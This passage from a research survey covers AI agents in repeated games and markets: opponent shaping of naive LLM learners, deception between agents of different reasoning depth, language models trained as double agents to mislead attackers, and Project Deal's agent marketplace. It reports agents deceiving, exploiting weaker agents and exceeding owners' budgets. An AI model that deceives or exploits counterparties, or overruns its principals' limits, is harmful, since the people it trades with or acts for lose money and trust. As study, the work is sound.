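The factor ∇₂*V*₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's strategy. The factor ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how agent 1 can alter the direction in which agent 2 learns.

For example, suppose agent 2 cooperates half the time at random. Agent 1 cooperates with probability *r* after agent 2 has cooperated, and always defects after it has defected. With *r* at 0.5 and the usual payoffs, agent 1 loses 0.75 per unit increase in *r*, so a naive learner lowers it. But each unit increase in *r* also raises agent 2's return on cooperating by 3, and agent 2's cooperation is worth 3 per unit to agent 1. LOLA therefore adds 3 × 3 × η. If η is 0.2, this term is 1.8, which exceeds the 0.75 loss, so agent 1 learns to reciprocate.

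In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, two naive learners ended up defecting against each other, while two LOLA agents learned to cooperate using something close to tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned more. In repeated matching pennies, two LOLA agents settled on the 50/50 equilibrium.

The original version of LOLA needs to know the other agent's parameters, though Foerster and colleagues also built a version that estimates them from behaviour. It also assumes that the other agent is naive. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a correction, calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because they expect to shape the opponent's learning without adapting to being shaped themselves. LOLA also looks only one learning update ahead, so it can't plan to accept a loss now for a gain many updates later.

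### Shaping without knowing how the other agent learns

Model-free opponent shaping, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, removes the need for a formula describing how the other agent learns. As *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) explains, the two agents play a series of games, and the opponent updates its strategy after each one as it normally does. The shaper is rewarded for its total payoff over the whole series, so it can learn by trial and error to accept a lower payoff in the first game, for example, if that makes the opponent easier to exploit in the fourth.

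Lu and colleagues' version used one agent to play and another to steer it. A 2024 successor, SHAPER, merged the two into a single recurrent network, whose internal memory carries over from one game to the next. Standard language models have no such memory, so ShapeLLM, a method from Garcia Segura and colleagues, puts the information from earlier games into the prompt.

Both players in their experiments were copies of Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. In each round, a player answered with a single token, such as C or D. The naive learner saw the rules and the last round's outcome, and reinforcement learning updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper also saw a running count of each outcome that continued across all five episodes of a trial, and its weights changed only at the end of the trial. After 200 to 300 rounds of training, each pair played 100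 games.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator scored 4 instead of 5, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Press and Dyson's. With these payoffs, an extortioner can't earn more than 3.67, whatever its extortion factor, and it never leaves its opponent with less than 1. The shaper earned more than 3.67, and its opponent earned far less than the 1 it could have had by always defecting. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply at first, held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further.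 By the end, the learner may have defected too rarely to discover that defecting would raise its score. The final scores don't show whether the learner would have recovered with more training.

In matching pennies, the rounds were split evenly between heads and tails, as at equilibrium, but the shaper matched the learner's coin almost every time. In chicken, each player wants the other to swerve, and a player gets 3 for going straight while the other swerves. If neither swerves, both lose 5. When two naive learners played each other, either could end up winning, depending on the run, but the shaper almost always won by going straight early in training until the learner gave way.

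In the last two games, shaping helps both sides. In the stag hunt, both players get 4 if they hunt the stag together, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing, while hunting hare is safe. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled for hare and got 1 each. With a shaper, every run ended with both hunting the stag, even though the payoffs were unchanged. In the altered prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The learner still had the same incentive to defect, but it earned almost three times what it would have earned against another naive learner. Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs would have worked less well, because the shaper would then cooperate even with a learner that defects.

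Garcia Segura and colleagues also checked that the shaper's extra information didn't explain its success. They gave one of two naive learners a count of outcomes that reset after each episode. The count made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies, and its apparent advantage in chicken reversed when they changed the other player's starting tendencies. Shapers beat learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, earning between 3.95 and 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma.

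However, the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game and opponent, which a real attacker might not be able to do. They also tested only one small model, in games with two actions and no conversation. A shaper that could talk might do better by making promises, or worse if its messages revealed what it was doing.

### Do language models think about their opponent?

The naive learners in ShapeLLM were evolutionary players in Press and Dyson's sense. Larger models that reason before each move might behave more like an opponent with a theory of mind. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models write a short rationale before every move in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Models from OpenAI and Google played against each other and ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat, and Anthropic's Claude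 3 Haiku joined for the last tournament. Strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase, and weak ones died out. The models saw the history of each match, but their weights never changed.

Two language models then classified a sample of about 3,200 of the nearly 32,000 rationales. Where the two agreed, 75.3% of the rationales by OpenAI's models and 76.6% of those by Google's considered the opponent's strategy. After an opponent defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76.2% of the time if the rationale modelled the opponent, and never if it didn't. Google's models retaliated 96.6% of the time if it did and 84.9% if it didn't.

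Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning drives the decisions, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers. OpenAI's "never" is based on only about 23 rationales. One of the coders also counted any reasoning based on the opponent's past moves as modelling, and a rationale for retaliating will usually refer to the defection that prompted it. The link may therefore come partly from how the coders defined modelling.

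The tournaments do show that models differ in how they adapt. When each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2.2% of the time and grew from 2 copies to 16 in a population of 24. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cooperated 95.7% of the time and died out. In one of the tournaments with longer matches, the most successful strategy was a simple program that estimated which of four strategies its opponent was using and played the best response. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, with models that were small even by the standards of the time. None of the ten classic strategies was an extortioner, so the results don't show whether a language model would recognise one.

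### What protects a learner

A learner that punishes defection can avoid being outscored. Tit-for-tat makes the two players' scores equal, while an extortioner with a factor of 3 demands three times its opponent's gain, so when they meet, both end up with 1 point a round. Tit-for-tat therefore refuses extortion automatically, but it scores 0.91 less a round than it would by giving in. That sacrifice is worthwhile if the extortioner notices and lowers its demands. Tit-for-tat doesn't suit every situation, though. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across all the conditions tested.

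A learner has to notice extortion before it can deliberately refuse it. Hilbe and colleagues point out that no single move reveals it. The extortioner above cooperates again 85% of the time after both sides have cooperated, so it looks like a reasonable partner with occasional lapses. The unfairness appears only when the two players' average scores are compared, so a learner that tracks only its own payoff can't detect it. Such a learner can still avoid the worst losses in ShapeLLM by switching to steady defection once its average falls below its security level of 1. That rule wouldn't stop an extortioner, which always leaves the learner slightly above that level.

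Learning from other agents' results protects against extortion in a different way. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, simulated players on a network. When players imitated others, extortion died out whatever the payoffs. It could persist when each player changed its strategy based only on its own immediate prospects. An extortioner's control over how well its partner does by cooperating doesn't extend to what the partner sees happening elsewhere.

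The naive learners in ShapeLLM had no such comparison because they learned only from games against the shaper. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that language models that keep training on their own interactions could be vulnerable in the same way, even to a counterparty that has no access to them. An owner can reduce the risk by training on dealings with many counterparties and by testing an update learned from one of them against the others before deploying it.

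## When one agent models more deeply than the other

An agent that thinks about what the other player wants can still lose if that player feeds it misleading evidence. Alon and colleagues simulated this in the repeated ultimatum game, then gave the receiver a defence that works without the receiver ever finding out what the sender is doing.

### Beliefs about beliefs

In these models, a belief is a set of probabilities that an agent updates as evidence comes in. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) starts with a game with two doors. The agent gains 10 points if it opens the door hiding a prize and loses 100 if it opens the door hiding a tiger. It can listen for a growl, which loses it 1 point, but 15% of the time it hears the growl from the wrong side. Opening a door makes sense only once the agent is at least 90% sure where the tiger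 is, because at 90% the expected value of opening the other door is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as listening. One growl takes the agent from 50% to 85% sure, and a second from the same side takes it to about 97%. Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

Now suppose a second agent can also open the doors. If the first agent treats it as background noise, the first agent learns less from the growls, because the other agent may have changed things between them. It also never learns how the other agent behaves. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's alternative, the interactive POMDP, the first agent has beliefs about where the tiger is and also about what the other agent wants, perceives and believes. The other agent may have beliefs about the first agent too, so the beliefs could nest forever. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut the nesting off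 at a finite depth to make the problem computable.

Alon and colleagues number the depths from −1:

- An agent of depth −1 follows a rule for reacting to events and doesn't model anyone.
- An agent of depth 0 tries to work out which kind of depth −1 agent it faces.
- An agent of depth 1 models a depth-0 agent, including how each move will change that agent's beliefs.

A depth-0 receiver considers only senders that don't model it. It can't simply add a depth-1 sender to its list of possibilities, because to predict that sender it would have to know what the sender expects it to do, and that depends on the decision the receiver is still trying to make.

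Game theorists avoid the circle by looking for a Nash equilibrium instead, so the limit applies to agents that reason in layers, not to all strategic reasoning. But Alon and colleagues note that this approach requires the agents to know the game and each other's behaviour. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add that an equilibrium doesn't specify what an agent should do if the other departs from it.

### Twelve rounds with a deceptive sender

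In Alon and colleagues' version of the game, the sender receives 1 unit in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. The depth-0 receiver assumes the sender is one of three types. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers equally often. The other two types are threshold senders, which try to keep as much as they can and never keep less than a minimum share, 0.1 for one type and 0.5 for the other. Both open with an offer near zero and raise it when the receiver refuses.

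The receiver does well against all of these senders. It recognises a threshold sender by the low opening offer and keeps refusing until the offers stop improving. It accepts whatever a random sender offers, because refusing would only lead to another random offer.

The depth-1 sender takes advantage of this. It wants the same things as a threshold sender, but it can simulate the receiver, and it opens with a fairly high offer. If a threshold sender would open this high in one game out of 200, and a random sender in one out of 11, a receiver that initially gave each type a one-third chance would then put 90% on the random type. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. A random sender produces every possible sequence of offers equally often, so no run of low offers can rule it out. In all 12 rounds of the simulations, the receiver thought it was probably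 facing a random sender.

On average, the sender with the 0.1 minimum kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and the sender with the 0.5 minimum kept 70% more. These percentages don't quite measure exploitation, because the deception produced the receiver's expectation. The receiver expected about half of the money, which is what a random sender gives away on average. A better baseline would be what the receiver would have earned from a sender that couldn't model it. Alon and colleagues also define a comparison with what a victim would earn if it saw through the bluff, but during the game a victim can only compare its actual reward with the one it expected.

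### Noticing a deception without understanding it

The receiver applied the rules of probability correctly, but these rules only divide 100% of the probability among the explanations it can imagine. If all of them are wrong, the least bad one still gets the highest probability. Alon and colleagues therefore added what they call the aleph mechanism, which checks whether any of the explanations fits the sender's behaviour well enough to be believable.

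A deceptive sender that imitates a random one must eventually behave differently. If it behaved exactly like a random sender for the whole game, the receiver would get what it expected and the sender would gain nothing. The receiver can notice the difference even if it can't model the deception. Alon and colleagues compare the sender to a parasite that enters an ant colony by looking like an ant. The guards can notice that it is eating instead of working, even if they don't understand parasites.

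After every round, the mechanism puts each type of sender through two tests. One asks whether the offers so far are typical of that type. For a random sender, the receiver can count how often each offer has appeared and require that

|observed frequency − expected frequency| ≤ δ × expected frequency

where δ sets how much deviation is allowed. This works badly with short records. The expected frequency is one in 11, or 9.1%, so with δ at 0.5 every offer must make up between 4.5% and 13.6% of the total. After 12 rounds, an offer that appeared once makes up 8.3% and one that appeared twice makes up 16.7%. All 11 offers would have to appear exactly once, which is impossible in 12 rounds, so even a truly random sender would fail. Alon and colleagues deal with this by letting δ change with the number of rounds.

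Counting also doesn't suit a threshold sender, whose next offer depends on how the receiver reacted to the last one. For such cases they use gzip, a common program for compressing files:

1. The receiver simulates many sequences of offers from the type of sender it is testing, adding one offer to each sequence per round.
2. It compresses each simulated sequence and records how much the sequence shrinks.
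3. It compresses the real sequence of offers in the same way.
4. The type passes if the real compression ratio lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ones.

A sender that offers 0.1 every round produces a sequence that compresses too well to look random. A larger δ makes this compression test stricter, whereas it makes the counting version more lenient. The compression test is probably quite coarse, because twelve offers are very little data for a compression program.

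In the other test, the receiver simulates the total reward it should have earned from each type, and checks that its actual total lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals. For example, a receiver that accepts everything from a random sender earns 6 units on average over 12 rounds. Its total has to lie between about 4.6 and 7.4 if ω is 0.1, and between about 5.4 and 6.6 if ω is 0.3. A larger ω therefore narrows the band and leaves a deceiver less room. Alon and colleagues write at one point that a small ω narrows it, but their algorithm and their results against random senders show the opposite.

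A type must pass both tests in every round. If it fails once, the receiver excludes it for the rest of the game, assuming that senders don't change type. When no type is left, the receiver concludes that it can't model the sender and stops acting on its beliefs about it.

### The punishment and what it costs

The receiver's next move depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, it switches to a minimax strategy, which guarantees its security level. In the ultimatum game, it uses a grim trigger, which means retaliating permanently after a single breach. It rejects every offer from then on, and both sides get nothing.

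The punishment hurts the receiver too, so a sender that expected the receiver to relent would keep deceiving it. The threat is credible because the punishment is part of the receiver's program, which the sender simulates before making an offer. The threat therefore relies on the same predictability that made the deception possible. Like a refusal to give in to extortion, the punishment can only deter a counterparty that predicts it.

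In Alon and colleagues' simulations, both types of deceptive sender still posed as random, but they now had to vary their offers and leave the receiver enough to keep its total within the band. When this was no longer profitable, they made an offer that triggered the punishment and ended the interaction. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

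A fairer split doesn't always leave the receiver better off. A random sender gives away half on average, so a sender that insists on keeping at least half gains little by imitating one closely. That sender dealt with the receiver only when the tests were lenient. Against the sender with the 0.1 minimum, some settings reduced the receiver's reward only slightly compared with having no defence, but others cut it by more than half. Depending on the settings and the sender, the receiver averaged from almost nothing to almost 0.5 a round. The sender can also simulate the tests and work out how much deception they allow, so the defence limits deception but doesn't end it.

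The check hurts the receiver most when the sender really is random. A band from the 30th to the 70th percentile by definition excludes about 60% of random senders on their final total alone, and a band from the 10th to the 90th excludes about 20%. Checking in every round raises these figures, because the receiver never readmits a type that has failed. The receiver then punishes a sender that meant no harm and won't change its behaviour in response. Under the strictest settings, the receiver lost most of its income from random senders, and no single setting was best against all three senders that Alon and colleagues tried.

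False alarms can also occur when the receiver has the wrong idea of how random or threshold senders behave, or when a sender is unexpectedly generous, because the reward band has an upper limit. Removing that limit would fix the second problem, but Alon and colleagues point out that generosity may itself be a trick, like the witch's in *Hansel and Gretel*. They suggest replacing the pass-or-fail result with a degree of confidence, so that the receiver doesn't end a relationship over one odd offer. They also see the mechanism as a possible model of paranoia, in which a person reads hostility into harmless behaviour because the alarm is too sensitive, without thinking too deeply about what others intend.

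### When the deceiver meets a deeper agent

An agent that deceives a shallower one can be vulnerable to a deeper one. Alon and colleagues show this with a zero-sum game in which chance picks one of two payoff tables. The row player may know which table applies, but the column player never does. They see each other's moves, but learn their payoffs only at the end. The numbers are what the row player wins from the column player:

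| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Table 1: Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Table 1: Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Table 2: Top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Table 2: Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An informed row player that doesn't model its opponent treats the three columns as equally likely. Under table 1, Top averages 2 and Bottom averages 0.67, so it plays Top. Under table 2, it plays Bottom. A depth-0 column player can infer the table from these moves, and keeps the row player's payoff at 0 by answering Top with Middle and Bottom with Left.

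Under table 1, a depth-1 row player bluffs by opening with Bottom. The column player concludes that table 2 applies and plays Left, and the row player wins 4. But a depth-2 column player recognises the bluff and plays Right, which wins 2 from the row player, who is still playing Bottom. The depth-1 row player can't represent an opponent that recognises its bluff, so it attributes the unexpected moves to chance and keeps losing.

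With the aleph mechanism, the row player notices that no depth-0 opponent would play like this and switches to minimax. In table 1, that means giving up its bluff and going back to the honest move, Top, which guarantees at least 0. The column player's best response is Middle, so neither side wins anything and the deeper opponent no longer has an advantage.

### Is more depth the cure?

An agent whose weakness is shallow modelling could try to model more deeply. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) simulated agents that modelled their opponents to different depths in four zero-sum games. Three were rock, paper, scissors and two five-action versions of it. In the fourth, each player held tokens numbered 1 to 5 and spent one per round, and the higher token won. Agents of depth 1 and depth 2 clearly beat shallower opponents, but going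 to depth 3 helped much less.

One possible reason for this is that the moves in rock, paper, scissors form a cycle. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, so three more steps of reasoning lead back to the same move. But the pattern was similar in the other games, so the cycle can't be the whole explanation.

One extra level can still be decisive. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, compared a depth-0 method with their own depth-1 method, Bayes-ToMoP, in a simple soccer game on a grid. The depth-0 method uses its results to infer which of several known strategies the opponent is playing, then picks the best reply. Bayes-ToMoP also predicts what an opponent reasoning in this way will infer. They won the following shares of games:

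| Opponent | Depth-0 method | Bayes-ToMoP |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the depth-0 method | 49.8% | 99.8% |
| Switches at random between fixed strategies | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Alternates between the two | 66.3% | 98.5% |

The deeper agent did slightly worse against the opponent that didn't reason about it, because it took longer to recognise that there was no reasoning to predict. When two Bayes-ToMoP agents met, neither had an advantage. In zero-sum games, the benefit of reasoning more deeply depends on how deeply the opponent reasons, so if every agent adds a level, they all do more reasoning without gaining an advantage.

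An agent can also overestimate how deeply its opponent reasons. Suppose an opponent always shows rock. A player who predicts rock shows paper and wins. A player who thinks the opponent expects paper will predict scissors, show rock and tie. A player who goes one step further, and thinks the opponent expects rock, will predict paper, show scissors and lose. Bayes-ToMoP guards against this by relying less on its deeper prediction when its win rate falls. The aleph mechanism assumes that the other agent is exactly one level shallower than the victim, so an agent two levels shallower can trigger the mechanism even though the victim could model that agent. Alon and colleagues suggest including all the shallower levels.

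Bayes-ToMoP also uses a falling win rate to detect strategies it hasn't met before, much as the aleph mechanism uses lower-than-expected rewards. It then learns a new best response instead of punishing the opponent. This avoids the waste of a grim trigger, but Yang and colleagues assume that the opponent keeps its strategy fixed during learning, which rules out opponent shaping.

Deeper modeling has uses beyond exploitation when both agents can gain. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2017) found in *Negotiating with other minds* that when neither side knows what the other wants, a first level of reasoning about the partner's mind helped little in negotiations, but a second helped a great deal. The second level let agents consider what their offers would reveal about their own interests. Human participants also used it when they negotiated with a program that was capable of it.

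Each level also takes more computation, because an agent that models another planner has to solve the other's planning problem as part of its own. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), one attempt to reduce this burden, explains that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the length of the game, that the space of beliefs can be infinite, and that nesting makes both problems worse. Even the small ultimatum game has 22 possible outcomes in each round (11 offers, each accepted or refused), which makes about 10<sup>16</sup> possible histories over 12 rounds. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the work by following a random sample of possible beliefs instead of all of them, but this does not reduce the number of plans.

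Language models don't calculate nested beliefs in this way, but they also do worse as the nesting gets deeper. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. Average accuracy fell from 73.5% with one level of reasoning to 20.0% with four, and people struggled as well. Many earlier tests overstated how deeply models reason, because their questions could be answered with fewer levels than the wording suggested.

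A model can fail at deep strategic reasoning even when it can work out a best response. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested models in games that required up to ten levels of reasoning. The models almost always acted consistently with what they said they expected the opponent to do. When Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 failed, it had usually miscounted how many steps it needed to work through, rather than miscalculated the replies.

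### Training a model to mislead an attacker

Deeper modelling can also protect an agent that has a secret. In *Playing Along*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained language models as double agents, which pretend to cooperate with an attacker while steering it towards a false conclusion. In one invented scenario, an attacker wants to know which department and team an employee, Diana, works in. If the attacker already knows that she is in the operations division, it will catch a defender that places her in another division. The defender then has to name a wrong team within operations, without being told what the attacker knows.

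The attacker was a language model that kept a trust score, starting at 5. It lowered the score when answers were evasive or contradicted what it knew, and ended the conversation if the score reached zero. The defender succeeded if the attacker finished confident of a wrong answer, without having learned anything true. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, using rewards for fooling the attacker, for correctly estimating what the attacker already knew, or for both. The hard scenarios in the table are those in which the attacker knew something at the start:

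| Defender | Fooled the attacker, hard scenarios | Fooled the attacker, all scenarios | Estimated the attacker's knowledge correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 13.2% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for fooling | 34.4% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for estimating | 40.6% | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for both | 42.4% | 51.3% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted | 34.4% | 57.8% | 48.9% |
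| GPT-5.4, prompted | 26.7% | 51.1% | 49.8% |

Training on either skill improved the other. The trained model also beat Gemini 3 Pro in the hard scenarios, though not overall. A defender that refused to answer fooled almost nobody. The scoring counts this as a failure, even though a refusal needn't reveal anything. Xiao and colleagues argue that an attacker that is refused will try again with a better method, but their experiment didn't test this.

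The best evidence that knowing the attacker's beliefs matters comes from a test that involved no training. When the researchers told the prompted Qwen3-14B what the attacker already knew, its success in hard scenarios rose from 16.7% to 59.4%, even though they didn't make it reason through more levels. A defender would normally have to discover this information, and the trained defenders learned to ask questions that brought it out.

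An attacker can make itself harder to fool by bluffing about what it knows. Against a bluffing attacker, Gemini 3 Pro's success in the hard scenarios fell from 34.4% to 20.8%, and that of the model trained on both rewards fell from 42.4% to 34.4%. The success of the model trained only to fool rose from 34.4% to 45.8% in the hard scenarios but dropped across all scenarios. More capable attackers weren't harder to fool. The prompted Qwen3-14B fooled an attacker based on Gemini 3 Flash in 36.0% of all scenarios and one based on GPT-5.4 in 50.7%. None of these attackers learned from earlier conversations, so the rates might not hold against one that did.

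Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that others could reverse the roles and train a model to deceive people who have done nothing wrong. Their results also suggest that a target might protect itself by asking about even one fact it already knows and checking whether the answer is true. The prompted Qwen3-14B fooled only 13.2% of attackers that knew something beforehand, which implies that it fooled roughly three quarters of those that knew nothing.

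## Markets where some agents are weaker: Project Deal and related experiments

When a person sends a weak agent to bargain with a stronger one, the person bears the loss. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured such losses in a market for its employees' belongings. Other researchers have run simulated markets with more models and higher stakes. Weaker agents usually got worse terms, but it is much less clear how the stronger agents got better ones.

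### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold on behalf of 69 employees for a week in December 2025, with a budget of $100 per employee. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers went into the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without checking back with their owners, and one bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

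Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants learned about the different models, and which market was real, only after a survey. The real market was one of the all-Opus ones. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners then met to exchange the goods. So nobody lost money by having Haiku, although the goods and the owners' wishes were real.

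Chance decided who got Haiku, so Anthropic could estimate what difference the model made:

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

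The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the model made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

The price estimates use all 782 deals in the four markets and compare sales of the same item. The median price was $12, so a weaker agent cost its owner about a fifth of the price of a typical item, whether it was buying or selling. Anthropic cautions that these figures overstate Opus's effect on the price if Opus was better at finding promising deals.

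Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic estimated for a single item. These averages mix different goods, so the Haiku buyers may have bought more expensive things. Or Opus sellers may have done especially well against weak buyers, as one would expect if they were exploiting them. The $2.45 estimate can't show which explanation is right, because Anthropic assumed in calculating it that a weaker buyer loses the same amount whoever is selling.

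One of Anthropic's examples suggests an explanation other than exploitation. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several buyers bid for it. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. The sale prices differed by $30, and $20 of that difference was already in the asking prices, which the agents set before either had a buyer to predict.

### Tougher instructions

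Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, and others wanted them to be nice to colleagues. The aggressive agents were not more likely to sell an item by a statistically significant margin. They sold for about $6 more, but their owners had set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. People chose these instructions for themselves, so this comparison is weaker than the one between models. Anthropic also notes that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that prompting does affect how agents perform.

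Other instructions can matter a great deal. In Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargained over supply-chain deals that lost value with every round of delay. The level of patience set in an agent's prompt affected the division of the gain more than any other factor, accounting for 90% of the variation that the analysis could explain. The best level depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. Telling an agent to be tough may do less than telling it how patient to be.

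### Losses that people didn't notice

The people with weaker agents in Project Deal mostly seemed not to notice. Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets and asked them to rank what their agents had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. This split could easily arise by chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference for Opus.

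Participants also rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. These similar averages don't establish that the deals were equally fair, because deals that were unfair to buyers and deals that were unfair to sellers could cancel out. Still, the satisfaction ratings showed no clear difference either, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. Anthropic worries that in a real market, people with worse agents might not realise they are losing out.

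Real markets could also be much harsher. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading mostly cheap goods with coworkers, and both models came from Anthropic. The company didn't make the market especially competitive, and nobody had searched for tactics that would break a particular agent, the way researchers did in the coffee market. A business that trades with thousands of agents would have more reason to search for them.

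### Electronics, cars and houses

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with more expensive goods. It tested nine models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The agents haggled for up to 30 rounds over the price of each of 50 real products, chosen from a set of electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another language model had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below wholesale cost to 20% above retail price.

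To work out what a weak agent costs its owner, Zhu and colleagues started with DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, on both sides. They then replaced one side with a weaker model and compared the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed:

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
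| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

A weak seller lost much more than a weak buyer, but in Project Deal they lost about the same. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the last column mainly reflects the properties.

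The 14% is a fall in price, not in profit as Zhu and colleagues describe it, and profit would fall more steeply. Suppose a product retails at $100 and costs the seller $70. The seller makes $23.90 with a 6.1% discount and $12.60, little more than half as much, with a 17.4% discount.

As a seller, OpenAI's o3 was the best at resisting discounts, but it closed too few deals to earn the most. GPT-4.1 got good prices and closed more deals, making 13.3 times the total profit of GPT-3.5, which sold readily but at thin margins. Among six Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones generally got better deals both as buyers and as sellers.

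"Stronger agents can exploit weaker ones to get a better deal," Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, says in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025). The experiment's best evidence for this comes from the many buyers that revealed their budgets when the seller asked, despite instructions not to unless necessary. Some sellers then based their offers on the budget, and some buyers paid more than the retail price even though they knew what it was. A seller that didn't know the budget would have had less reason to ask for more than retail. Zhu and colleagues found this pattern by reading a sample of the conversations, so they can't say how much of the overpayment it explains.

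Much of the damage did not require a skilled opponent. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. One buyer agent with a $500 budget agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone. Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, with a difference of nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels, even though they were always instructed to get the lowest possible price. Part of that gap is automatic, since a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. But agents with generous budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford, which would cost their owners money even against a seller with no information about them.

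### A larger total, divided less evenly

A more capable agent might also create more value for both sides by finding deals that a weaker one would miss. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for both effects in more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The agents divided up items, negotiated treaties or jointly chose which public projects to fund. The researchers ranked the models by their scores on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

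More capable agents raised the joint gain but also took more from weaker agents. Zhang and colleagues report that play turns from fair to exploitative at a capability level within the range of current leading models. A weaker agent can lose even when the joint gain grows. For example, if two agents would have split a gain of 10 equally, but a stronger agent raises it to 12 and keeps 8, the weaker one gets 4 instead of 5.

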